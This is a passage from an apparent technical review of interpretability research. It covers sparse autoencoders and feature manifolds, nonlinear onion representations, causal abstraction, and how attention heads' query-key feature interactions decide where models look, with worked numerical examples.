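The same saving is available at other distances, so the loss alone doesn't explain why the SAEs stopped at two entries per dimension. The encoder is the likely reason. A ReLU feature with a fixed offset that is active within 9° of its direction at distance 1 is active within about 60° at distance 2, so it can't pick out the same narrow piece at every distance. A TopK encoder with no offsets can do this, because doubling the activation doesn't change the ranking of its dot products. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on these shapes, so their reassuring result may not extend to TopK.

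The theorem doesn't cover TopK either, but Dalili and Mahdavi have another result that limits what any dictionary can do with too few active features. If a feature fills part of a space of q dimensions and only k entries may be active for it, with k less than q, then keeping the error below ε takes a number of directions that grows at least as fast as

(1/ε)^((q−k)/k)

With one active entry, halving the length of the error requires twice as many directions for a circle and, once the error is small, at least eight times as many for a four-dimensional feature. When the number of active entries k reaches the feature's dimension q, a fixed set of q directions is enough if strengths may be negative. Real SAEs cap the total number of active entries, not the number per feature, so it is unclear how often this bound applies.

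Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of fine tiling in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. If a dictionary had cut a manifold into many pieces, neighbouring directions would be nearly identical, but few were. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 directions had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were never active. This is decent evidence against very fine tiling, but it doesn't rule out coarser tiling, such as a circle cut into twenty pieces, where neighbours have a similarity of 0.95.

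### Reading features in groups

Defenders of dictionaries can rightly reply that if a dictionary reconstructs activations well, its directions and strengths together must preserve the geometry, because one can calculate the reconstruction from them. The twenty directions contain the circle, which disappears only when someone reads them one at a time. Fel and colleagues similarly describe SAEs as fragmenting geometry more than losing it. Bhalla and colleagues accept the defenders' argument and give direct evidence for it. When they compared different SAEs, the individual directions matched poorly, but the features' strengths gave highly consistent coordinates for points on a given manifold.

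The reply depends on how well the SAEs reconstruct the activations, and many of these SAEs left 12–15% of the variance unexplained. It also assumes that someone can identify which features belong together. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping similar directions, but this can fail because directions that belong together can be perpendicular, like the two axes of a plane or pieces a quarter of the way around a circle from each other.

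Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they are active. They record each feature as sᵢ = 1 when active and −1 when not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. Given the activity of all the other features, Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Captured manifolds should produce mostly positive links between features, shattered ones mostly negative links, and diluted ones a mixture.

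In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperatures, these links clearly separated the three groups. The probability that one feature is active given that another is, a simpler measure, worked about as well, but similarity of direction did not. Applied to a whole SAE without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

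Shi and colleagues point out that the Ising model assumes any combination of features can be active, which is false for a TopK SAE because it fixes the number of active features. The links may still be useful for finding candidates, but they don't prove that two features are directly related. The small test covered three concepts in one model. Shi and colleagues say that a comparison on shared ground truth would be needed to rank this method against grouping by direction across different settings. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call grouping after training a workaround, because features that contribute to several manifolds blur the pattern.

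The alternative is to learn the groups during training. Dalili and Mahdavi trained a dictionary for GPT-2 with 4,096 groups of six directions, in which 20 groups could be active at once. They tested whether the features that best detect a family of concepts, such as weekdays, can also be used to tell which member is present. With at most six directions per family, a classifier identified the member 86% of the time using their groups and 69% using the best ordinary SAE. In a similar dictionary for Mistral 7B, one group held all the months in calendar order.

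But the grouped dictionary recovered only 98.7% of the increase in prediction loss caused by setting the activations to zero, against 99.6–99.7% for ordinary SAEs, so it left at least three times as much unrecovered. Automated descriptions of its groups were also slightly less accurate, perhaps because one description has to cover several related values.

### Unstable features and weak steering

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts often learn different features. Manifolds are one possible explanation. The four-direction dictionary can be rotated by any angle and still reconstruct the circle exactly, so two SAEs could have no features in common and both represent the circle correctly.

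Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random start. A feature counted as reappearing if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Together, these unstable features spanned much the same subspace each time, which suggests that the SAEs learned different directions within a shared subspace.

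That region had an effective dimension of roughly 450–500, out of GPT-2's 768, which is far larger than any of the manifolds described so far. A circle wouldn't count as unstable by this test, because turning its four directions by 45°, the worst case, still leaves a similarity of 0.71. The unstable features were mostly rare ones for things like word fragments and punctuation, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. The choice of directions therefore seems to partly explain the instability, but this experiment doesn't show that feature manifolds are responsible.

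Weak steering has a similar explanation. Suppose an activation is at (1, 0) on the circle and we want to move it to (0, 1). Adding the second direction at strength 1 gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle and only halfway to the target angle. To get within 9° of the target by adding alone, we need a strength of 6.3, which makes the vector more than six times its natural length. Removing the old feature and adding the new one at strength 1 reaches the target exactly, but we would have to know that the two features belong to the same circle.

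Wurgaft and colleagues studied a model that predicts images of a car on a hill. When they moved the activation in a straight line between two positions, it left the manifold, and the predicted car became blurred or ambiguously placed. When they moved the activation along the manifold's curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

Geometry is probably only part of the problem. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark that scores steering from 0 to 2, on which SAE features averaged 0.165 and prompting 0.894. A method that also adds a single direction, the difference between average activations with and without the concept, scored 0.239, so using one direction doesn't fully explain the SAEs' low score. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples instead of their automated descriptions brought their performance close to that of a fine-tuning method.

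*Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how closely other dictionary directions crowd around a feature and how much steering it takes to produce a fixed effect with that feature. The rank correlation between the two was as strong as −0.55 in Gemma 2 models but only −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B. This is some evidence that a feature's neighbours matter for steering, but directions can be crowded together without belonging to a manifold.

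Steering with a whole group can work well. When Dalili and Mahdavi added a vector from their month group to Mistral's activations, the probability that the next word would be a month rose from 5.6% to 78.7%, while vectors from other groups raised it to at most 8.3%. They didn't run the same test with single SAE features, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from using a group.

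## Nonlinear representations: information not stored along directions

A weekday circle or a colour surface is curved, but it still lies in a fixed subspace. Some information might not lie in any such subspace. A network represents a variable nonlinearly if no fixed subspace of the activations holds that variable separately from the others. In that case, a standard linear readout, which takes a weighted sum of the activation's values, can't recover the variable. A linear swap, another standard tool, replaces the part of an activation in one subspace with the corresponding part from another run, and it can't change the variable without changing something else.

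### Two digits on one line

Suppose a network stores two digits, a and b, along a single direction with strength

x = a + 0.1b

If a is 7 and b is 3, the strength x is 7.3. Anyone who knows the scheme can recover both digits exactly by rounding x down to get a, then computing b = 10(x − a). But no weighted sum can round a number down. If the digits are independent and all values are equally likely, the best linear estimates explain 99% of the variance in a and 1% of the variance in b.

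A swap has the same problem. Suppose a second run holds the digits 2 and 8, so its strength is 2.8, and we want to copy only its b into the first run, which should give 7.8. Swapping the part along the direction gives 2.8 instead, because it replaces both digits. We can't swap a smaller subspace, because the only one a line contains is the zero point. We have to remove a from both numbers, exchange the remainders and put the first a back.

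A dictionary with one entry reconstructs this activation perfectly, at strength 7.3. The entry would be strongest on passages where a is 9, so its label would probably describe a and leave out b. Even a dictionary that lost b would explain 99% of the variance.

The code meets one of Chris Olah's two conditions for a linear representation, because the contributions of a and b add together. It fails the other condition, that scaling should change only a feature's intensity. Multiplying b's contribution of 0.3 by ten gives 3, which stands for a different digit in a different place. The digit b would also fail a third condition that Olah considered in Anthropic's 2024 updates, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity apart from some noise.

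### Onion codes in recurrent networks

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports a code of this kind in networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps what it has read in a single vector. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes these networks as using a vector's direction to store which symbol appeared and its order of magnitude to store the position. Researchers call these onion representations because one has to peel off the largest layer to read the next.

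With two symbols, A and B, and two positions, a simplified version works like this:

| Sequence | Strength along A | Strength along B |
|---|---|---|
| B, B | 0 | 1.1 |
| B, A | 0.1 | 1 |
| A, B | 1 | 0.1 |
| A, A | 1.1 | 0 |

The second symbol is A in the second and fourth rows. The two strengths always add up to 1.1, so any linear readout must rise steadily or fall steadily down the table, and it can't be high in those two rows and low in the others. A linear readout can easily identify the first symbol, because it only has to separate the top half of the table from the bottom half.

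Csordás and colleagues tested the idea by intervening on the networks' representations. In the smallest networks, swapping linear subspaces did not reliably replace the symbol at a chosen position, but an intervention that learned a scale for each position and worked through the onion's layers did. Larger networks had linear representations. This suggests that a network may use an onion code when it has too few dimensions to give each position its own subspace.

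These were small networks trained on artificial sequences, and the task suits the code unusually well. A network holding 7.3 can output 7, subtract it, multiply the remainder by ten and repeat the process to get 3. Transformers have less need to pack a sequence into one vector, because they keep a vector for every earlier token and can retrieve information from it with attention. Scale codes also need precision, because an error of 0.1 in x changes b by a whole digit, and interference between features in superposition could easily cause errors of that size.

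### Scale in language models

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. This is weaker evidence for linearity than it may seem, because the studies they list, on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and other tasks, found causal variables with linear methods, which would miss an onion code. The nonlinear part of an SAE's error doesn't prove that nonlinear representations exist either, since the encoder can produce it from purely linear features.

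Transformer layers read rescaled vectors, so their computation depends far more on a vector's direction than on its scale, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes. This is a reason to doubt that a vector's overall length carries much information. But rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the vector's parts. If an activation is (7.3, 10) and the second coordinate is always 10, the ratio after rescaling is still 0.73, and a later layer could recover both digits of 7.3 from it.

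In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested the role of activation length in seven language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the full activation, the activation rescaled to length 1, or the length alone. The rescaled activations worked nearly as well as the originals, while length alone was barely better than guessing. Length still affected how well the models worked. When they steered strongly towards a concept, letting the vector grow slightly longer reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the steering effect. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) similarly suggests that direction mainly affects which tokens the model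 attends to, while length affects how strongly later layers process a vector.

This is good evidence that broad concepts such as sentiment aren't stored in an activation's length. It has little bearing on onion codes, which depend on the scale of one component relative to others. A network would also more plausibly use an onion code for the items in a list than for sentiment. The number circles in Llama-3.1-8B are more relevant. Llama could have stored a number's digits at different scales along one line, but its circle with period 10 keeps the last digit in a subspace that a linear probe can read.

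A dictionary can also use a nonlinear encoder to look for information that ordinary SAEs miss. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built one from matching pursuit, an older method for finding sparse sums. At each step, the encoder:

1. finds the dictionary direction that best matches what remains of the activation;
2. subtracts the part along that direction;
3. repeats the search on the remainder.

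Each step applies a linear operation to the remainder, but the remainder depends on which direction the previous step selected, so no single linear map can perform the whole encoding. On four vision and vision–language models, this encoder explained more variance than standard SAEs with the same number of active features. In models trained on both images and captions, it also found more features that responded to both, whereas standard SAEs mostly learned separate features for images and text.

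The researchers regard the better reconstructions as indirect evidence that the encoder extracts features that aren't linearly accessible, but a more careful search for ordinary directions could also explain them. Matching pursuit wouldn't solve the two-digit problem either. Its first step would find the direction, give it a strength of 7.3 and subtract the full amount. It can separate layers that point in different directions, but it would need the scales to separate two values on the same line.

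Nonlinear methods have also helped with interventions on language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition track on finding where models store particular variables. Entrants submitted a map from activations to variables, and the organisers checked whether swapping a variable changed the model's answer as predicted. The only team that entered the track made substantial gains with low-dimensional and nonlinear maps. This may be because the models store some variables nonlinearly, but a more powerful map can also make a swap succeed whether or not the model has the variable.

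### Matching any algorithm to any network

The second explanation is a general problem for causal abstraction, a framework that defines what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Researchers propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether an addition carries a one. They then look for an invertible map φ that turns the activation into new coordinates, one of which should behave like that variable. The test uses activations from two runs, h₁ and h₂:

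1. Compute φ(h₁) and φ(h₂).
2. Replace the chosen coordinate of φ(h₁) with the one from φ(h₂).
3. Apply φ in reverse and let the network continue.

The test succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. The usual method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation for φ, so it swaps a linear subspace. A rotation can't work for the two-digit code, but the map φ(x) = (a, b) works perfectly, so nonlinear codes seem to need nonlinear maps.

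Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without limits on φ, almost any network passes the test for almost any algorithm. In Geiger and colleagues' summary, the theorem assumes, roughly, that the network gives the right answers on the task, that it is large enough for the algorithm to fit inside it, and that the functions between its layers are roughly one-to-one, so that different inputs keep different activations.

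These assumptions allow φ to act as a lookup table. It can identify the input from its activation and assign the variable whatever value the algorithm would give it. After a swap, it can return an activation that leads to the required output. The explanation would pass every test even though φ, not the network, would be implementing the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with random weights. In a task that requires working out that John gave the drink to Mary, the swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time. A random network has learned nothing about who gave what to whom, so the success must come from the map. But such maps can be hard to find. Geiger and colleagues point out that in other experiments, even multilayer reversible networks failed to learn maps that the theorem guarantees exist.

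Researchers who allow only linear maps are assuming that the network's code is linear instead of testing whether it is. But if they allow any map, finding one that works shows nothing about the network, and the paper argues that there is no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

### How to restrict the map

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network matched by an unrestricted map implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives control over the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs. Suppose a network judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. If it compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results, an explanation fitted to shapes and faces should also work for arrows. There is no reason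 to expect this of a lookup table built for the original inputs. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

Requiring generalisation is sensible and doesn't assume a linear code. But generalisation is a matter of degree, and a flexible map might generalise to similar prompts without reflecting how the network works. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes using linguistic theory to decide which rules are worth testing. This would rule out strange algorithms, but a sensible algorithm can still match a network that doesn't implement it, as the result with random weights shows.

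The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that these can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose one coordinate, g, is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and later layers ignore it. Another coordinate, n, controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Both nouns are singular, so n is −1 for both. Now use the new coordinates

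p = g and q = n − g

For "man", p is −1 and q is 0. If we replace p with the value for "woman", +1, and convert back, n becomes q + p = 1. The model now produces "are", which makes it look as if the subject's gender caused the plural verb. The map has connected a direction that only distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a map for this absurd rule in the language model Pythia-1B. They found another for the carry in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where the rule is much more plausible. Rotations alone had failed to locate a carry variable in that model, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates made the swaps work. For example, the model should answer 91 to 27 + 64, and a swap that removed the carry could change the answer to 81. The earlier failure of rotations therefore does not necessarily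 mean that the code is nonlinear.

Two checks indicated that the model doesn't normally use this feature. The direction that separated prompts with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer, whereas for subject–verb agreement, a genuine feature, the two could be aligned. Removing both dimensions lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The removal test isn't conclusive because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, but removing a carry feature that the model relied on should have lowered accuracy more.

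### Decoding a variable and using it

Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit in which a variable can be decoded perfectly but plays no part in the computation. The circuit performs the task with two pairs of objects. One internal value, D₁, records whether the first pair matches. Another, D₂, records the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects and copies to the output. An analyst can tell whether the second pair matches by checking whether D₁ equals D₂. This nonlinear readout is always right, but the circuit itself never compares D₁ with D₂.

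The evidence for onion codes in recurrent networks goes beyond a successful readout. The proposed rule is compact, with a scale for each position, and interventions based on it change the output as predicted where linear interventions fail. To support a similar claim about a language model, a map that reads a variable from the activations would need to work on prompts worded differently from those it was fitted on. A map of the same complexity should fail on a copy of the model with random weights. Removing the variable should also impair the behaviour it supposedly supports.

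The most direct evidence would come from finding the part of the model that reads the code. If a later component uses b from x = a + 0.1b, its response should rise as x goes from 7.0 to 7.9, drop back at 8.0 and rise again in the same way. If the component reads x linearly, its response would keep rising. Researchers could measure this by changing x in small steps, without training a map.

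## Attention patterns: deciding where to look

Even a dictionary that correctly listed every feature at every position, with no reconstruction error, could omit the step that determined the model's answer. Before an attention head copies information from earlier in the text, it selects which positions to copy from by comparing activations at different positions. The model never writes the resulting weights to the residual stream, so a dictionary that describes one activation at a time has no entry for the comparison.

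### Scores as sums over feature pairs

The score that a head gives position j while processing position i is the dot product of a query and a key, (Qx_i) · (Kx_j), leaving aside a constant that models divide by. Suppose a dictionary describes x_i with strengths f_a and x_j with strengths g_b, and that d_a and d_b are the corresponding directions. Multiplying out the two sums gives

score = Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b w_ab + (terms for the offsets and reconstruction errors)

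where w_ab = (Qd_a) · (Kd_b)

The strengths depend on the text, but w_ab depends only on the dictionary and the head's weights. It is the effect on the score of having feature a at the position the head is computing attention for (the query side) and feature b at a position it might read from (the key side). If 100 features are active at each position, the score has 10,000 such terms.

As an example with invented numbers, take a text that mentions Aunt Mary Sue and Uncle Bob and breaks off after a second "Aunt Mary". At that last token, the feature "Mary" has strength 2 and the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" has strength 1. One head has these values of w_ab:

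| Query-side feature | Key side: "follows Mary" | Key side: "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | −0.2 | 1 |

At "Sue", the two key-side features have strengths 1 and 2, so the score is

(2 × 1 × 1.5) + (2 × 2 × 0.1) + (1 × 1 × −0.2) + (1 × 2 × 1) = 5.2

At "Bob", they have strengths 0 and 2, and the score is 2.4. If these were the only two positions, softmax would give "Sue" e^5.2/(e^5.2 + e^2.4), or 94% of the attention.

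If the 1.5 in the table were 0, the scores would be 2.2 and 2.4, and "Sue" would get only 45%. The features at every position would stay the same, so nobody could predict the change from the lists alone.

Softmax also makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others. If the text had also mentioned an Aunt Mary Ann, and "Ann" also scored 5.2, the first head's attention to "Sue" would fall from 94% to 49%, although nothing at "Sue" or at the last token had changed. A term that adds 10 to every position's score has no effect on the pattern, even though it would come first in a ranking by size.

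### What a fixed pattern leaves out

An attribution graph shows which dictionary features influenced which others on one prompt, so it might seem to supply what a bare list lacks. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced, however, the attention patterns are constants taken from the original run. The influence that passes through one head, from a source feature at position j to a target feature at position i, is

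source strength × A_ij × (e · OVd)

where d is the direction the source feature writes and e is the direction the target feature reads. The graph treats A_ij as a given number. This makes every influence linear, so the influences on a feature add up exactly to its input, but the graph can't show where A_ij came from.

Ameisen and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph connected features for "Sally" on the earlier token directly to the output. This is correct, but it explains only that the model said "Sally" because the name was in the text. The usual explanation is induction, in which an attention head finds a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and copies it. The graph did not show how the head found that token. Older methods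 could reveal this, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might be a step backwards here.

Another prompt asked when the Second World War ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options and to a feature active on the tokens after it, but didn't show how the model picked 1945. The researchers searched manually and found three features that were active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind.

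Holding attention patterns fixed can also make an important input look irrelevant. When the model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acted mainly by changing which tokens the heads attended to.

They defend fixing the attention patterns as a way of splitting the problem in two, and attention isn't central to their main case studies. The practice is still common. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) fixes the patterns when it builds graphs for language models, and *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces an image generator, leaves to future work the question of why the model attends where it does.

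### Tracing a pattern back to its features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing explanation of attention scores to the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It expands each score into feature pairs as above, keeps the terms for offsets and errors, and ranks all the terms by size.

They also had to find out which heads mattered for each connection. This is hard when two features are several layers apart, because information can pass through a different chain of heads on each route. With 30 heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, there are 31⁴, or about 920,000, routes across four layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only features in adjacent layers. The contribution of head h to a connection is then

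f_s f_t (d_t · O_h V_h d_s) × A_h

where s is the source feature, t is the target feature and A_h is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. The cost is that influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, so that part of the graph may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt.

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carried the name forward seemed to combine a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. To see how the model had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name, Kamath and colleagues looked at the connections from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". Most ran through another small set of heads, where query-side features for first names matched key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". This resembles textbook induction, except that the reported matches are on kinds of name rather than the literal word "Aunt".

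To test this, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only where the selected heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts instead. The features stayed available to the rest of the model, so the change is good evidence that they affect the answer by directing attention. Producing it required intervening on about 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

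A version with "Aunt Mary Sue" produced the structure in the invented table. "Mary" matched "token after Mary", "name of an aunt or uncle" matched itself, and the cross terms were weak. The two matches are independent reasons to look at the same token, though Kamath and colleagues say that even this account is a dramatic simplification.

On the multiple-choice question, the decisive heads matched a query-side feature indicating that the model was about to answer such a question with key-side features for a correct answer (later summarised in *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). The heads also had a weaker tendency to attend to correct answers whatever the query. Suppressing the correct-answer features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer, which Kamath and colleagues regard as confirming the mechanism. The new graph explains how the model found the option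 it had marked as correct, but they couldn't determine how it had recognised 1945 as correct, because reconstruction errors obscured the inputs to the correct-answer features.

They also asked the model, in French, for the opposite of "petit" (small). The earlier graph had shown features for "small" leading to features for "large", but not why the meaning flipped. A limited group of heads was responsible for the change. Suppressing the query-side features for "opposite" in those heads made "large" much less likely, and the model began to produce synonyms of "small", such as "faible". Suppressing key-side features for adjectives had a similar but smaller effect.

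### Comparisons made inside a head

In those cases, attention retrieved information that an earlier layer had already computed. In another case, the result came from the comparison attention makes when deciding where to look. Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. They expected the model to recall the fruit's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

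Two groups of attention heads compared the colour token with "banana". In the first group, pairing "banana" with "yellow" raised the attention score, and pairing it with "red" lowered it. The second group had the opposite response. When heads in the first group attended to "banana", they wrote features for a plausible property, which led to "Yes". Heads in the second group wrote features for a discordant statement, which led to "No". The features that the two groups read from "banana" varied somewhat between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

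Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads switched their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. A list of features would contain "banana", "yellow" and eventually "plausible property", but the knowledge that "banana" and "yellow" go together is in the values of w_ab.

One can't infer those values from the similarity between the dictionary's directions. Luger and colleagues studied a head where the activations for countries and their own cities were positively aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 after subtracting the averages. After applying the head's query and key matrices, the similarity was −0.47, so the head attends less to a country's own cities. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country when one was foreign, the country token attended most to the foreign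 city 98% of the time.

Conversely, the head that selects multiple-choice answers treats different features as almost interchangeable. It also operates in sentiment classification and dialogue, where entirely different features are active. The features from these tasks look unrelated in the dictionary and are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together, apparently because they all mark content as relevant.

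In the dictionaries' favor, all these explanations use dictionary features, and raw tokens would have been much less informative. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the city-avoiding head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a". The top feature pair was Ivory Coast with Zambia, because an earlier head had written Zambian features at "a". Changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Here the dictionary supplied the right variables, but explaining the attention still required the head's weights to connect them.

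Even then, it explains one prompt at a time. Luger and colleagues found a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. The feature pairs suggested that the head did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

### Features spread over heads and layers

A head may also be the wrong unit to explain. The year-linking head also joins the pieces of long words and connects line breaks, which helps to measure line width. A single attention behaviour might be split among several heads, each of which looks confusing on its own. Researchers call this attention superposition.

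In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for features that span several attention heads in an 18-layer transformer. They present the results as preliminary, like thoughts shared at a lab meeting. Their method learns 100,000 features for one layer. Each feature reads from one position and writes to another, using a learned combination of the layer's attention patterns to move information between them. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the method usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. The restricted features also looked worse, because they more often linked tokens with no apparent relation.

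Combining heads adds flexibility, so we would expect some improvement. The size of the gain and the poorer quality of the single-head features make the result more persuasive, but they don't show that the model has split any particular behaviour across heads.

Jermyn and colleagues also trained SAEs on the value vectors from layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads. One SAE covering both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error. They consider this significant evidence that attention features extend across layers. A simpler explanation could be that concepts stay in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 10 and heads in both layers read them. Each concept would then require an active feature in both of the separate SAEs, but only one in the joint SAE. That alone could halve the number of active features, even if no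 single step of attention is split between the layers.

Further evidence suggests that attention computations are spread across heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced attention layers with thousands of simpler heads, each of which writes along one direction and is active on few tokens. About 25% of these simpler heads were spread over several of the original heads. One, which performs induction for the word "you", was divided almost equally between two original heads in Pythia-160M. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found parts of a model's query and key weights that act across heads to attend to recent tokens.

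Luger and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier Anthropic research, nevertheless wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear across several heads together. The "you" unit doesn't qualify, since both of its heads recognisably perform induction.

### Finding the directions that heads compare

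Expanding a score over a whole dictionary produces an unwieldy number of terms. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates w_ab for every pair of features from the weights, without running the model on any text. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, that is about 268 million numbers per head. A few query directions, each matched with one key direction, would be more manageable.

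Jermyn et al. tried to learn such matched pairs but couldn't reproduce the attention patterns well with a reasonable number of them. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance, and adding more barely helped. He et al. also found that their replacement heads performed worse with fewer dimensions for queries and keys. Some of the conditions that determine where heads attend may therefore depend on several dimensions at once.

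Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, allow for this by looking for a subspace instead of a single direction. The researcher first names a property, such as belonging to the category that the prompt asks about. The method then has three steps:

1. Collect queries q with keys k that match them on the property, and with keys that don't.
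2. Average the matrix qkᵀ over each set and subtract one average from the other.
3. Use a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into matched pairs of directions ordered by importance, to find the few pairs that account for the difference.

They applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and ask which box holds one of them. The heads used 2–3 dimensions for an object's place in the order and 9–10 for its identity. Swapping both parts between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention from one box to the other, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. The method left some of the score unexplained, and it can only find properties that researchers specify in advance.

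In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) apply the singular value decomposition to the head's own query–key matrix, QᵀK, which doesn't require a named property. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives some reason to expect the resulting directions to be meaningful. It reports that in a toy model, a few such directions accounted for a score only when a relevant pair of features was present.

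To explain why a head attends to a particular token, Franco and colleagues split the activation into what each earlier component wrote along each direction. They remove the most influential pieces one by one until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. They recompute the softmax over all positions each time, which accounts for competition between positions, and they adjust for the rotation of queries and keys that many models use to encode position. Kamath and colleagues had left both competition and position as open problems. They had no automatic way to find inhibitory effects at competing positions, and they hadn't studied how a head would attend to the more recent of two aunts.

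On the task of working out who received a drink, the method's explanations for Gemma 2 2B had an average of 87 components, down from 688 with its predecessor. Most of the pieces it identified used a single direction. This needn't conflict with the failure to learn matched pairs, because one choice on one prompt may depend on one direction even if the head needs many directions across all text.

The pieces are often hard to label, though. Automated descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of them in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. These figures overstate how many pieces have good labels, because a description only had to fit the strongest examples reliably better than random ones.

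Researchers are also building such information into attribution graphs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention units as nodes and show which feature pairs contributed most to where each unit attends. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changed the model, training GPT-2 further so that its heads used fewer connections. Explaining 90% of the influence between features then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads, on average over ten graphs. The retrained model is easier to trace, but its attention patterns may differ from those of the original.

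With these methods, researchers can often explain why a head attended to a particular token in a particular prompt. Predicting where it will attend in other prompts is harder, partly because of softmax. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can follow the rule "read A if it is present, otherwise read B" just by giving A a higher score. If A scores 8 and B scores 5, B gets 5% of the attention when both are present and nearly all of it when A is missing. An explanation based on a prompt without A would correctly identify the features that make the head read B, but would not show that A could override them.

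## Computation spread across layers

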